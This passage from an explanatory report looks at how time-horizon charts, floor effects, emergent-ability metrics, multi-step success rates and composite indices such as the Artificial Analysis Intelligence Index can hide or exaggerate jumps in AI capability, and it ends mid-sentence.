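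### Does each doubling mean the same thing?

Nguyen and Fithian point out that, even where tasks are plentiful, the same proportional increase in time horizon can reflect very different improvements in capability. They refitted METR's data for 26 models with a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. METR's chart therefore shows the move from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks and the move from 30 minutes to five hours as equal tenfold rises, though the first takes only a small improvement and the second a much larger one.

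When difficulty rises slowly with task length, a modest gain in ability can thus look like a jump, while a steep rise in difficulty can hide a real jump. Nobody knows how quickly difficulty rises beyond 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the present pattern to continue. If METR estimates a horizon by extending the curve past its longest task, the estimate therefore relies on an untested assumption about difficulty as well as on sparse data.

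They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than the horizons from their own improved curve were. METR's chart may therefore show relative ability well even where its hours are wrong.

### Asking for higher reliability

Critics of the 50% standard can reply that the length of METR's longest tasks is no longer a limit once people require reliable work. At 80% success, Opus 4.6's horizon is only about 70 minutes, and METR has plenty of tasks of that length. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the 80% level to argue that forecasts overstate what AI can do. Naam compares horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's combined index with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work, and finds the extrapolated ones 33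 and 41 times as long. Part of that gap must come from differences between the tasks, since METR's are tidier than most real jobs and its researchers have found that models do worse on messy ones.

Requiring 80% success only postpones the limit. If the 80% horizon started at 70 minutes and doubled every four months, it would reach 16 hours in about fifteen months. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's creators, explains in a January 2026 METR note that METR doesn't measure the 80% horizon separately. One curve with two adjustable numbers has to fit all the results, so better performance on very hard tasks can make the curve shallower and lower the 80% horizon. A jump on long tasks could then look like a loss of reliability. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve, but the suite has too few tasks to fit one well.

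Some work needs a success rate far above 80%. Kwa notes that tasks where errors are serious or hard to spot may be worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths. Even passing all 300 would show only that a model's failure rate was probably below 1%.

Faulty tasks are a bigger obstacle. Suppose that 1% of the tasks at every length are impossible to pass. A model's observed success rate is then 0.99 times its true rate, so it needs a true rate of 50.5% to score 50%. At Opus 4.6's slope, this shortens the 50% horizon by only 3% and the 80% horizon by 8%. But to score 99%, a model would have to pass every sound task. Any model that sometimes failed even the shortest sound tasks would have a 99% horizon of zero, however capable it was.

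METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. That is a reasonable guess about the long run, but we can't use it to tell whether a particular model has made a jump in reliability.

### Longer tasks and other measures

METR has since extended its method in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, 2026, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and that some AI capabilities are still growing exponentially. Longer tasks raise the limit, at considerable cost. But the lengths of the new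 tasks are estimates, and METR's earlier estimates were less accurate than its timings.

METR is also trying a measure that doesn't need ever-longer tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, with help from either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

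The November update also includes more open-ended tasks that call for judgement, and models did much worse on these. In one, they had to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful.

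## Scores near zero, and whether sudden jumps are real

METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that result didn't show how close the models had come, because a near miss and a hopeless attempt both count as zero. A benchmark's floor is its lowest score, where models of different ability all get about zero. A floor hides progress much as a ceiling does, and it can also make steady progress look like a sudden jump once the score rises above it.

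### How a floor hides progress

Suppose two models each try a 40-item test once. The older model has a 1 in 5,000 chance of solving each item, and the newer one has a 1 in 200 chance. The newer model is 25 times as likely to solve an item, but on average it solves only 0.2 of the 40. If *p* is the chance of solving each item, the chance of scoring zero is (1 − *p*)<sup>40</sup>, which is 99% for the older model and 82% for the newer one, so both will most likely score zero.

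The gap between them is 3.2 logits, or 16 months of progress at the rate in the earlier ceiling example, 0.2 logits a month. Two more gains of the same size would raise the success rate to 11% and then to 76%, so the four models would solve about 0, 0, 4 and 30 items. Ability rose in equal steps, but a chart of the scores shows a long flat stretch and then a jump. The jump can't be expressed in months of prior progress either, because the earlier rate on the chart was zero.

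Testers can measure tiny success rates by running each item many times, which takes more compute. On multiple-choice tests, guessing keeps the expected score well above zero. With four options, a model that knows 5% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 28.75% on average. On a 40-item test, that is only about half a standard error above the 25% expected from pure guessing.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

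In the early 2020s, language models seemed to gain some abilities all at once as developers made them larger. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Google's LaMDA models stayed close to zero until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion did far better.

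Chance-level scores misled researchers on another test, Word in Context, in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its design or training was to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and without such a redesign. Researchers could not have told from the earlier flat scores whether a larger model of the same kind would succeed.

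In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule had created many of these jumps. Their argument has three steps:

1. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The chance *p* that a token is right rises smoothly with the number of parameters *N*. For illustration, they use *p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)<sup>*α*</sup>), where *c* is positive and *α* is negative.
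2. If the answer has *L* tokens and the scoring rule requires all of them to be right, the model scores about *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. This treats errors as independent, which the researchers admit is not true.
3. If the scoring rule instead counts wrong tokens, the result is about *L*(1 − *p*), which changes in proportion to *p*.

The table works this through for an answer of five tokens.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average score on 40 items |
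|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.1% | 1.3 |
| 70% | 1.5 | 16.8% | 6.7 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59.0% | 23.6 |

From each row to the next, per-token accuracy rises by the same amount, and the average number of wrong tokens falls by one. But the share of fully correct answers rises by 3 points, then 14, then 42.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped on the longer answers, but when they rescored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions, and even the smallest models then scored above chance. Part of the jump was a floor effect, because a test of *n* items cannot measure a success rate much below 1/*n*. The two largest models were also far apart in size, at 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so any improvement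 between those sizes would appear as a single step.

They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks and the source of many of the claimed jumps. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence, and two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed cases. One of these requires an exact match with the right answer. The other gives full marks if the model rates the correct option as the most likely, and zero otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 49% to 51% can therefore move the score from zero to full marks. These counts would be weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics.

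The team also produced jumps by changing the scoring. They trained small image-recognition networks whose accuracy on handwritten digits rose smoothly with size. When they gave credit only if a network classified a whole set of digits correctly, the scores rose suddenly instead.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that larger models assigned more probability to the right answers even while their scores stayed near chance. They doubted that the scoring fully explained the jumps, because it didn't account for why scores rose sharply when they did.

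The experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a metric can create a jump, and make it very likely that one did so in the arithmetic results, but they don't prove that every jump has this cause. They write in the paper that language models may still have emergent abilities, although Schaeffer made a stronger claim in an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

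### Thresholds that remain under smoother metrics

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct reply. It compares models by training loss instead of size. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token in a large body of text, and the loss measures how badly it does so on average. The loss for a single token is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. An average loss of 2.2 means a typical probability of about 11%.

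The team trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text, and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and English and Chinese versions of a set of maths word problems. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

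Du and colleagues repeated the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability that models gave to the correct option also stayed at chance until the same point. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, so that lower is better, improved earlier, but they argue that this early improvement didn't reflect knowledge. With four options, a model that is certain of an option it picked at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score by spreading its probability evenly, without learning any answers.

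This weakens one of the 2023 results from Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that jumps in the LaMDA models' performance disappeared under the Brier score. Part of that smooth improvement may have been of this kind. A continuous metric can reveal hidden progress, but analysts still have to check that the progress is in the ability they want to measure.

Yet Du and colleagues found that scores began to rise gradually past the threshold, rather than jumping. The finding supports the view that forecasters sometimes cannot predict an ability from weaker models' scores, but it is not evidence that the ability appears at full strength. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to models trained on that mix of text, and the team does not claim that larger models will reach further thresholds.

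Later work suggests that scores often don't improve smoothly and predictably. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 (39%) improved predictably as the loss fell. Some scores on the other 28 fell, fluctuated or showed no trend, so these tasks were not all cases of sudden jumps. The pattern could also depend on the set-up. Scores on one test of common sense rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that choosing the metric carefully removes some of this irregularity but not all of it.

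### Sudden learning inside a model

A jump in scores is more convincing if researchers also find a sudden change inside the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats a claim of emergence as stronger when it holds across different metrics, prompts and subsets of the data, and when a mechanism explains it.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for such a mechanism in Pythia, a family of small open models. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs for each. Pythia's developers had saved checkpoints, copies of each model at many points in its training. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. For example, a model given "1 … 9 1 … 8" should predict "9".

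The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then shot up between two neighbouring checkpoints, which were at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but when this happened varied widely between runs of the same size, and some runs of the smaller models never learned it.

The team then took the attention patterns of 16 attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, from the checkpoint just after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. The earlier model could then do most of what the later one could, which is good evidence that something in the model had changed abruptly.

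A probability near zero can look flat while its logarithm is climbing, so plotting probabilities can also hide gradual progress. But Baherwani and colleagues also trained small models on an artificial task with 16 separate rules, and even the loss, which is logarithmic, fell in sharp steps as the models learned one rule after another. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, which a single badly chosen metric could not explain.

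Chance complicates both sides' account of scale. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small models of each size to add long numbers, changing only the random starting values and the order of the training data. They tested the models on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that could not. The split remained under a continuous measure of error. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, while the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success.

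Researchers usually train only one model of each size because repeating large runs is expensive. If the chance of learning a skill rises from 40% to 60% from one size to the next, a chart with one model per size can easily show the smaller model failing completely and the larger one succeeding completely. The jump between those two models is real, but the size at which it appears is partly luck, and another model of the smaller size might have learned the skill.

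Zhao and colleagues also reset part of a 500-million-parameter model 80 times, each time retraining it on a mix of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies scored near zero and others scored 25% or more. The low-scoring copies had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The jump therefore came largely from a trivial skill, but someone who saw only the scores might have taken it for a gain in knowledge.

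These experiments make it hard to argue that all sudden jumps come from the metric, but they tested narrow skills in models far smaller than today's. A frontier model learns very many skills, and if it learns them at different times, its average performance can still improve smoothly. Nobody has shown with experiments like these that a broad ability, such as mathematics, appears abruptly in a frontier model.

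The dispute over emergence is about how scores change with model size or training, whereas a capability jump is measured over time. Even if ability grows smoothly with computing power, a company that suddenly trains with ten times as much can release a model well ahead of the trend. An ability can also appear abruptly in the middle of a training run without the public seeing the change, because the public sees only the finished model.

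### A job with 32 steps

Many real jobs are all-or-nothing, like exact-match scoring. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post on the dispute, compares them to clearing a hurdle. An athlete's jump height improves gradually with training, but the chance of clearing a one-metre bar rises sharply. The post accepts that a different metric can smooth the curve, but argues that some jumps are still real because much reasoning depends on several steps all succeeding.

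A shorter version of the earlier 100-step job has 32 steps, as many as a simulated cyberattack that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test models. A single mistake still ruins the job. Suppose an old model gets each step right 90% of the time and a new one 98%. If mistakes are independent, the old model finishes 0.90<sup>32</sup>, or 3%, of jobs and the new one 0.98<sup>32</sup>, or 52%. The score on a benchmark that averages over single steps rises by 8 points.

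For someone who wants the job done, 3% and 52% are the better description. If the user can tell when a job has succeeded, they now need an average of about two attempts per success, down from 29. If they can't tell, the old model was useless, and the new one may still be too unreliable to use.

But the rise from 3% to 52% doesn't show that progress sped up. The table shows what happens if the number of mistakes keeps halving.

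| Mistakes per 100 steps | Steps right | 32-step jobs finished |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 90% | 3% |
| 5 | 95% | 19% |
| 2.5 | 97.5% | 44% |
| 1.25 | 98.75% | 67% |

If each halving of the error rate takes six months, progress is steady, though it seems to slow down in the middle column and take off in the last. The new model in the example makes 2 mistakes per 100 steps instead of 10, which is 2.3 halvings, or 14 months of progress. It is on trend if it came out 14 months after the old model, but if it came out after four months, it is ten months ahead of trend, which is a capability jump.

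The gain in finished jobs also depends on job length. The same improvement adds 8 points on a one-step job, 55 on a 19-step job, and 49 on a 32-step job. On a 500-step job it adds almost nothing, because both models nearly always fail. An all-or-nothing metric can therefore exaggerate a change at one length and hide it at another.

The error rate per step is therefore better for judging whether a model has departed from the trend, while the completion rate is better for judging what the change means in practice. A jump in usefulness can be real even when the model improved gradually. People who follow only the completion rate get little warning of such a jump, and those who follow only the average step score may underestimate it.

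*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same relationship as the length of job a model can complete. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it can complete a job of about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps with success rate *s*. For *s* = 50%, the old model in the example can complete about 7 steps and the new one about 34. The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that the model never corrects a mistake.

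Both assumptions can fail. If the old model noticed and repaired half of its mistakes, it would finish 19% of the 32-step jobs instead of 3%. Other models get worse as they go. Sinha and colleagues gave models the simple job of looking up numbers and keeping a running total, and told them exactly what to do at each step. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 steps its chance of having made no mistake had fallen below 50%. If its reliability had been constant, its accuracy would have been at most about 95.5% on every step, including the first.

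One cause was that models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reasoned before answering avoided this problem and could complete many more steps. GPT-5 completed over 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. For a success rate of 50% or more, the formula puts the two less than 0.2 percentage points apart in accuracy per step. A benchmark of single steps would need thousands of items to detect that difference. Testers therefore have to run long jobs to learn how models perform on them, and can record the mistakes at each step.

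## How averaging over many tests dilutes a jump

No single test covers everything an AI model can do, so several groups combine many benchmarks into one number, called a composite index. An index can rise by an ordinary amount even when a model improves enormously on one of its tests. This can happen even if every test is sound and no score is near its ceiling or floor.

### The dilution formula

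If an index is the plain average of *k* tests, a gain of *d* points on one test raises the index by *d*/*k*. If the tests have different weights, a gain of *d* points on a test with weight *w* raises the index by *w* × *d*.

Suppose an index averages twenty tests, and a new model goes from 10% to 70% on one of them while its other scores stay the same. The index rises by 60/20, or 3 points, the same as if every score had risen by 3 points. On the test itself, the gain is 3.0 logits, which is 15 months of progress at the rate of 0.2 logits a month used in earlier examples. But if the index has been rising by one point a month, a 3-point rise is only three months of progress, and a model released three months after its predecessor would look on trend.

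Three points is also a common difference between one release and the next. On the Intelligence Index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored four points higher than GPT-6 Sol, according to the company's *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points and GPT-6.2 Astra gained five, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

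The index would usually rise more than it does in this example, because a new model rarely gets the same score as its predecessor on nineteen tests out of twenty. If the model also gained three points on each of the other tests, the index would rise by almost six. An attentive reader might notice that, but six points is not far outside the usual range, and the total doesn't show that one test accounts for about half the rise.

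### When other scores fall or stop moving

Small losses on other tests can cancel a jump in the average. In the example, a drop of 3.2 points on each of the other nineteen tests would leave the index where it was. On a 400-item test with scores near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 3.5 points, so any one of these losses could easily be chance. Nineteen such losses together would be very unlikely to come from chance, but they could have a common cause, such as training that makes the model give up sooner or write shorter answers.

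GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows a mild form of this. It led its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 7 points in a separate index of coding agents, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). It was 19 points ahead on one test and 8 ahead on another, but 4 behind on a third. It also did worse on GDPval-AA, a set of office tasks from 44 occupations, where it took 24 turns per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took 45.

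Saturated tests dilute broad jumps as well as narrow ones. Suppose models score about 95% on fifteen of the twenty tests, so only five can still show much improvement. A gain of 20 points on each of those five raises the index by only 5 points.

The fifteen saturated tests still add noise. With 400 items per test, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 1.5 points on each test, and the fifteen together contribute a standard error of about 0.3 points to the index. A real gain on one of the five useful tests would have to reach 6 points to move the index by that much. With 100 items per test, both standard errors double. If the index dropped the fifteen saturated tests, the jump from 10% to 70% would raise it by 12 points instead of 3.

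### How one public index works

Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, introduced in November 2026, is a weighted average of nine benchmarks. The benchmarks fall into four categories, each worth a quarter of the total.

| Category | Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Office projects lasting several weeks | 91 | 15% |
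| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 657 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Reasoning over long documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a command line | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work through a command line | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics reasoning | 40 | 10% |
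| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge (10%) and avoiding false answers (5%) | 3,000 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Hard reasoning and knowledge questions | 1,000 | 10% |

A model that went from zero to full marks on AutomationBench-AA would raise its overall score by five points, as much as GPT-6.2 Astra improved over GPT-6 Astra. None of the nine benchmarks is devoted to mathematics.

AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Artificial Analysis converts this rating to a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing the result by 2,000. It fixes a model's rating when the model joins the index, so models added later don't change that model's total.

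The published results for GPT-6 Astra are detailed enough to trace where its gain came from. Artificial Analysis announced that it scored 53 on version 4.3 of the index, which had eleven weighted components, compared with 47 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table multiplies each of the larger reported gains by the component's weight, using the current conversion for AA-Briefcase.

| Component | Weight | Gain on the component | Gain on the index |
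|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding false answers | 5% | 41 points | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 19 points | 1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 4.5 points (90 Elo) | 0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 9 points | 0.4 |
| Factual accuracy | 10% | 4 points | 0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 4 points | 0.4 |

These add up to almost exactly six points, so gains and losses on the remaining components must roughly cancel out. Two components accounted for about four of the six points. The largest change was a drop from 92% to 51% in how often the model gave a false answer when it did not know the right one. This added only two points to the index, as much as GPT-6.2 Sol's whole gain in November.

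### How revising an index changes the size of a gain

GPT-6 Astra's reported gain on the Intelligence Index changed twice within about a week. At first, OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reported the testers' finding that it had "similar performance" to GPT-5.6 Sol. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 of the index, on which GPT-6 Astra led by four points. By September 9, the company had moved to version 4.3, and the lead was six points.

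The difference came from the choice of tests. Version 4.2 dropped the saturated GPQA Diamond and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. Version 4.3 replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, and replaced a customer-service test with AutomationBench-AA. These changes fit the arithmetic above, since a better model has more chance to pull ahead on a test with more room for higher scores. They don't establish that six points is the true gap. GPT-6 Astra was strong on both of the tests that version 4.3 added, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which tied with it for first place, was stronger on AA-Briefcase and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming.

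Artificial Analysis had planned these changes for version 5 and had held back updates to keep the index stable during several big launches. It made some of the changes early because the best models were improving so fast. The delay left the index least sensitive just as the new models came out.

Frequent revisions also make scores hard to compare across versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 in August, but 51 in September on version 4.3 of its index. VentureBeat reported that an earlier overhaul, in January 2026, lowered the top score from 73 to 50 or below. The index went through nine versions between January and November 2026, counting minor ones. Plotting scores from different versions as one line would show drops in capability that never happened. To measure a jump in months of prior progress, an analyst needs scores for the new model and several older ones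 on the same version. This requires rerunning the older models, which may be impossible if their developers have withdrawn them.

### Medians, caps and win rates

Other ways of combining scores treat the jump from 10% to 70% differently. For simplicity, suppose the model scores 80% on each of the other nineteen tests before and after the jump.

| Rule | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
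| Mean | 76.5 | 79.5 | 3.0 |
| Median | 80.0 | 80.0 | 0 |
| Interquartile mean | 80.0 | 80.0 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 72.1 | 79.5 | 7.4 |
| Mean capped at human level | 96.0 | 100.0 | 4.0 |
| Mean win rate | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0 |

The median is the middle score, so a gain that stays entirely below or above the middle doesn't move it. The interquartile mean leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Here it discards the test with the jump both before and after the gain, because even at 70% that test has the lowest of the twenty scores.

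The geometric mean multiplies the scores together and takes the twentieth root. It responds to ratios, so a sevenfold gain on one test raises the index by about 10%, whatever the other scores are. That makes it the most sensitive of these rules to the jump. But a rise from 1% to 7% has the same effect, even though it takes only six more correct answers on a 100-item test. If any score is zero, the index is zero. If several scores were near zero, a few lucky answers would therefore change the index a lot.

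The capped mean counts each of the model's scores as a share of the human score, up to 100%. Suppose people score 50% on every test. The jump then raises the capped mean by four points, but a rise to only 50% would have raised it by the same amount. If people scored 10% on the test where the jump happened, the model would already have been at the cap, and the mean wouldn't change at all. A cap at human level is a poor choice for anyone watching frontier models, which already exceed that level on many tests.

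A win rate is the share of rival models that a model beats on a test, and the mean win rate averages this over all tests. The table assumes nine rivals, of which the model beats six on every other test and all nine on the test with the jump. The model already ranked first on that test when it scored 10%, so raising its score to 70% doesn't change its mean win rate. Had it been last, overtaking all nine rivals would have raised its mean win rate by five points, whether it scored 70% or just above the best rival. The mean win rate can show that a model has overtaken others, but not how far ahead it is once it ranks first.

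### Hard games in the Atari suite

Researchers who trained programs to play video games ran into these problems years earlier. Their standard test was a suite of 57 Atari 2600 games. They usually rescaled each score so that random play was 0% and a human reference player was 100%, then reported the mean or median over all the games.

In 2020, Badia, Piot and colleagues at DeepMind presented *Agent57*, the first deep-learning program to beat the human reference on all 57 games. They compared it with several other programs, including DeepMind's MuZero.

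| Measure | MuZero | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|
| Games above human level | 51 | 57 |
| Mean score | about 5,660% | about 4,770% |
| Median score | about 2,380% | about 1,930% |
| Mean capped at human level | 90% | 100% |

MuZero had a higher mean and median score than Agent57. It scored many times the human level on most games but made no progress on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall*, which require long exploration before a player earns any points. Neither average showed these failures or Agent57's success on the same two games.

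*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) points out that a program can score zero on almost half the games without affecting its median score. With 57 games, it can score zero on up to 28 of them.

The capped mean reflected MuZero's failures, but each game can add at most 1.75 points to it. A program that went from nothing to human level on *Montezuma's Revenge*, one of the suite's most famous challenges, would gain only those 1.75 points. Agent57 scored about twice the human reference on that game, but the portion above the reference didn't count toward the capped mean. Agent57's capped mean was 100%, so no later program could improve on it by this measure.

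Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean because it varies less than the median when researchers have only a few runs per game. They also recommend a performance profile, a curve that gives the share of runs above each possible score. The profile is more useful for spotting a jump on a few games, since the interquartile mean may discard those results. But the profile doesn't identify the games, so a reader still needs each game's score.

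### What averages do well

Averaging over many tests reduces noise, which makes a broad gain easier to detect, but it also dilutes a gain confined to one test. Suppose the difference between two models has the same standard error, *σ*, on each of *k* tests, and the errors are independent. The standard error of the average difference is then *σ*/√*k*. If the new model gains *g* points on every test, the average gain is *g*√*k*/*σ* standard errors, compared with *g*/*σ* on a single test. If it gains *d* points on only one test, the average gain is *d*/(*σ*√*k*) standard errors, compared with *d*/*σ* on that test alone. With twenty tests, averaging multiplies the number of standard errors by about 4.5 for the broad gain and divides it by about 4.5 for the narrow one.

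A gain on one small test can be noise. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so for two models near 50%, the standard error of the difference can be almost 9 points. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 12 points higher on it than GPT-6 Sol, which is weak evidence on its own. But Artificial Analysis also found gains on office tasks, long documents, hard exam questions and factual accuracy, along with fewer false answers. Because the four-point rise in the index comes from many tests, it is more convincing than any single result.

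An index also makes selective reporting harder. If a new model is no better than the old one and its developer runs twenty independent tests, there is a 37% chance that at least one score will rise by two standard errors or more. A developer who publishes only that score can present luck as a breakthrough. An outside index with a fixed list of tests prevents this. Epoch AI's index accepts scores from developers' reports but adds results from Epoch's own tests and from independent leaderboards, which are published whether or not the model did well. Artificial Analysis runs all models under the same conditions, and tests with private questions or answers made up 45% of the weight in version 4.3 of its index.

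Artificial Analysis is confident that its index is a more useful synthesis for comparing language models than any other. That may be true for a buyer who needs one model for many kinds of work and so cares about overall performance. But for someone watching for a dangerous or valuable new ability, one test out of twenty may be the only one that matters.

### Publishing the parts along with the total

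The obvious remedy is to publish the individual scores alongside the average. In Sebastian Raschka's gallery of language models, Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 overall on the Intelligence Index, but its category scores range from 13.0 in science to 40.6 in knowledge work.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates one underlying ability from many benchmarks instead of averaging their scores. Epoch AI also calculates separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. A mathematics score of 170 means a model does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general score of 170. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low general scores despite being very capable in their own field.

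Barry and Lee (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, give these figures for September 2026:

| Model | General | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | – | – |

The highest general score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, GPT-6 Astra's two-point general lead over Fable 5.1 equals less than two months of progress. The lead may also be partly luck, because Epoch AI's 90% intervals for several earlier models are roughly three to five points wide. In mathematics, GPT-6 Astra set a record, scoring four points above its own general score, a gap equal to about three and a half months of general progress. In software engineering, it was three points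 behind Fable 5.1. The general scores alone would have made the two models look almost interchangeable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) notes that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places by November.

A high score in one field doesn't by itself show a jump, because a developer's models can be consistently strong in that field. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in most generations, Anthropic's Claude models have done better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general scores predict. Fable 5.1's lead in software partly continues that pattern. To tell whether GPT-6 Astra made a jump in mathematics, an analyst would have to compare its score of 170 with the earlier trend in mathematics scores, not with its general score.

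Domain scores are averages too, so they can hide a gain in one branch of mathematics or one type of programming. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a 2023 article in *Science*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues argued that researchers should also break results down by the features that make a task easy or hard, and report the result on every item. Other researchers could then look for patterns that the original team had not considered, without paying to run the model again.

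As of 2026, Artificial Analysis publishes scores for individual benchmarks along with its index, but each benchmark score is itself an average over items, and the way it is calculated can affect how far apart models appear. For AutomationBench-AA, the index uses the average share of objectives that a model completes in each workflow, with no credit for a workflow in which it breaks a rule. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5%, less than two points ahead of the runner-up, Grok 4.6. But Artificial Analysis also found that GPT-6 Astra completed every objective without breaking a rule in 41.6% of workflows, compared with 32.1% for Claude Fable 5.1.

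Testers who keep their questions private could still number them and publish which ones each model passed. Outsiders could then count the questions that a new model was the first to solve, even if the average score had barely changed.

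## Indices that estimate one underlying ability from many tests

An average gives a saturated test the same weight as a test that still separates the best models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reduces this problem by using a latent-scale index. This means that Epoch AI estimates one ability per model and one difficulty per benchmark that together best explain all the scores it has collected. Such an index can record a jump beyond what an older test can measure, but only if it includes some tests that are still hard for the new model. It also dilutes a gain confined to one field.

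### The equation and the fit

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, written by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, uses the same S-shaped curve as the earlier ceiling examples, but gives each benchmark its own version:

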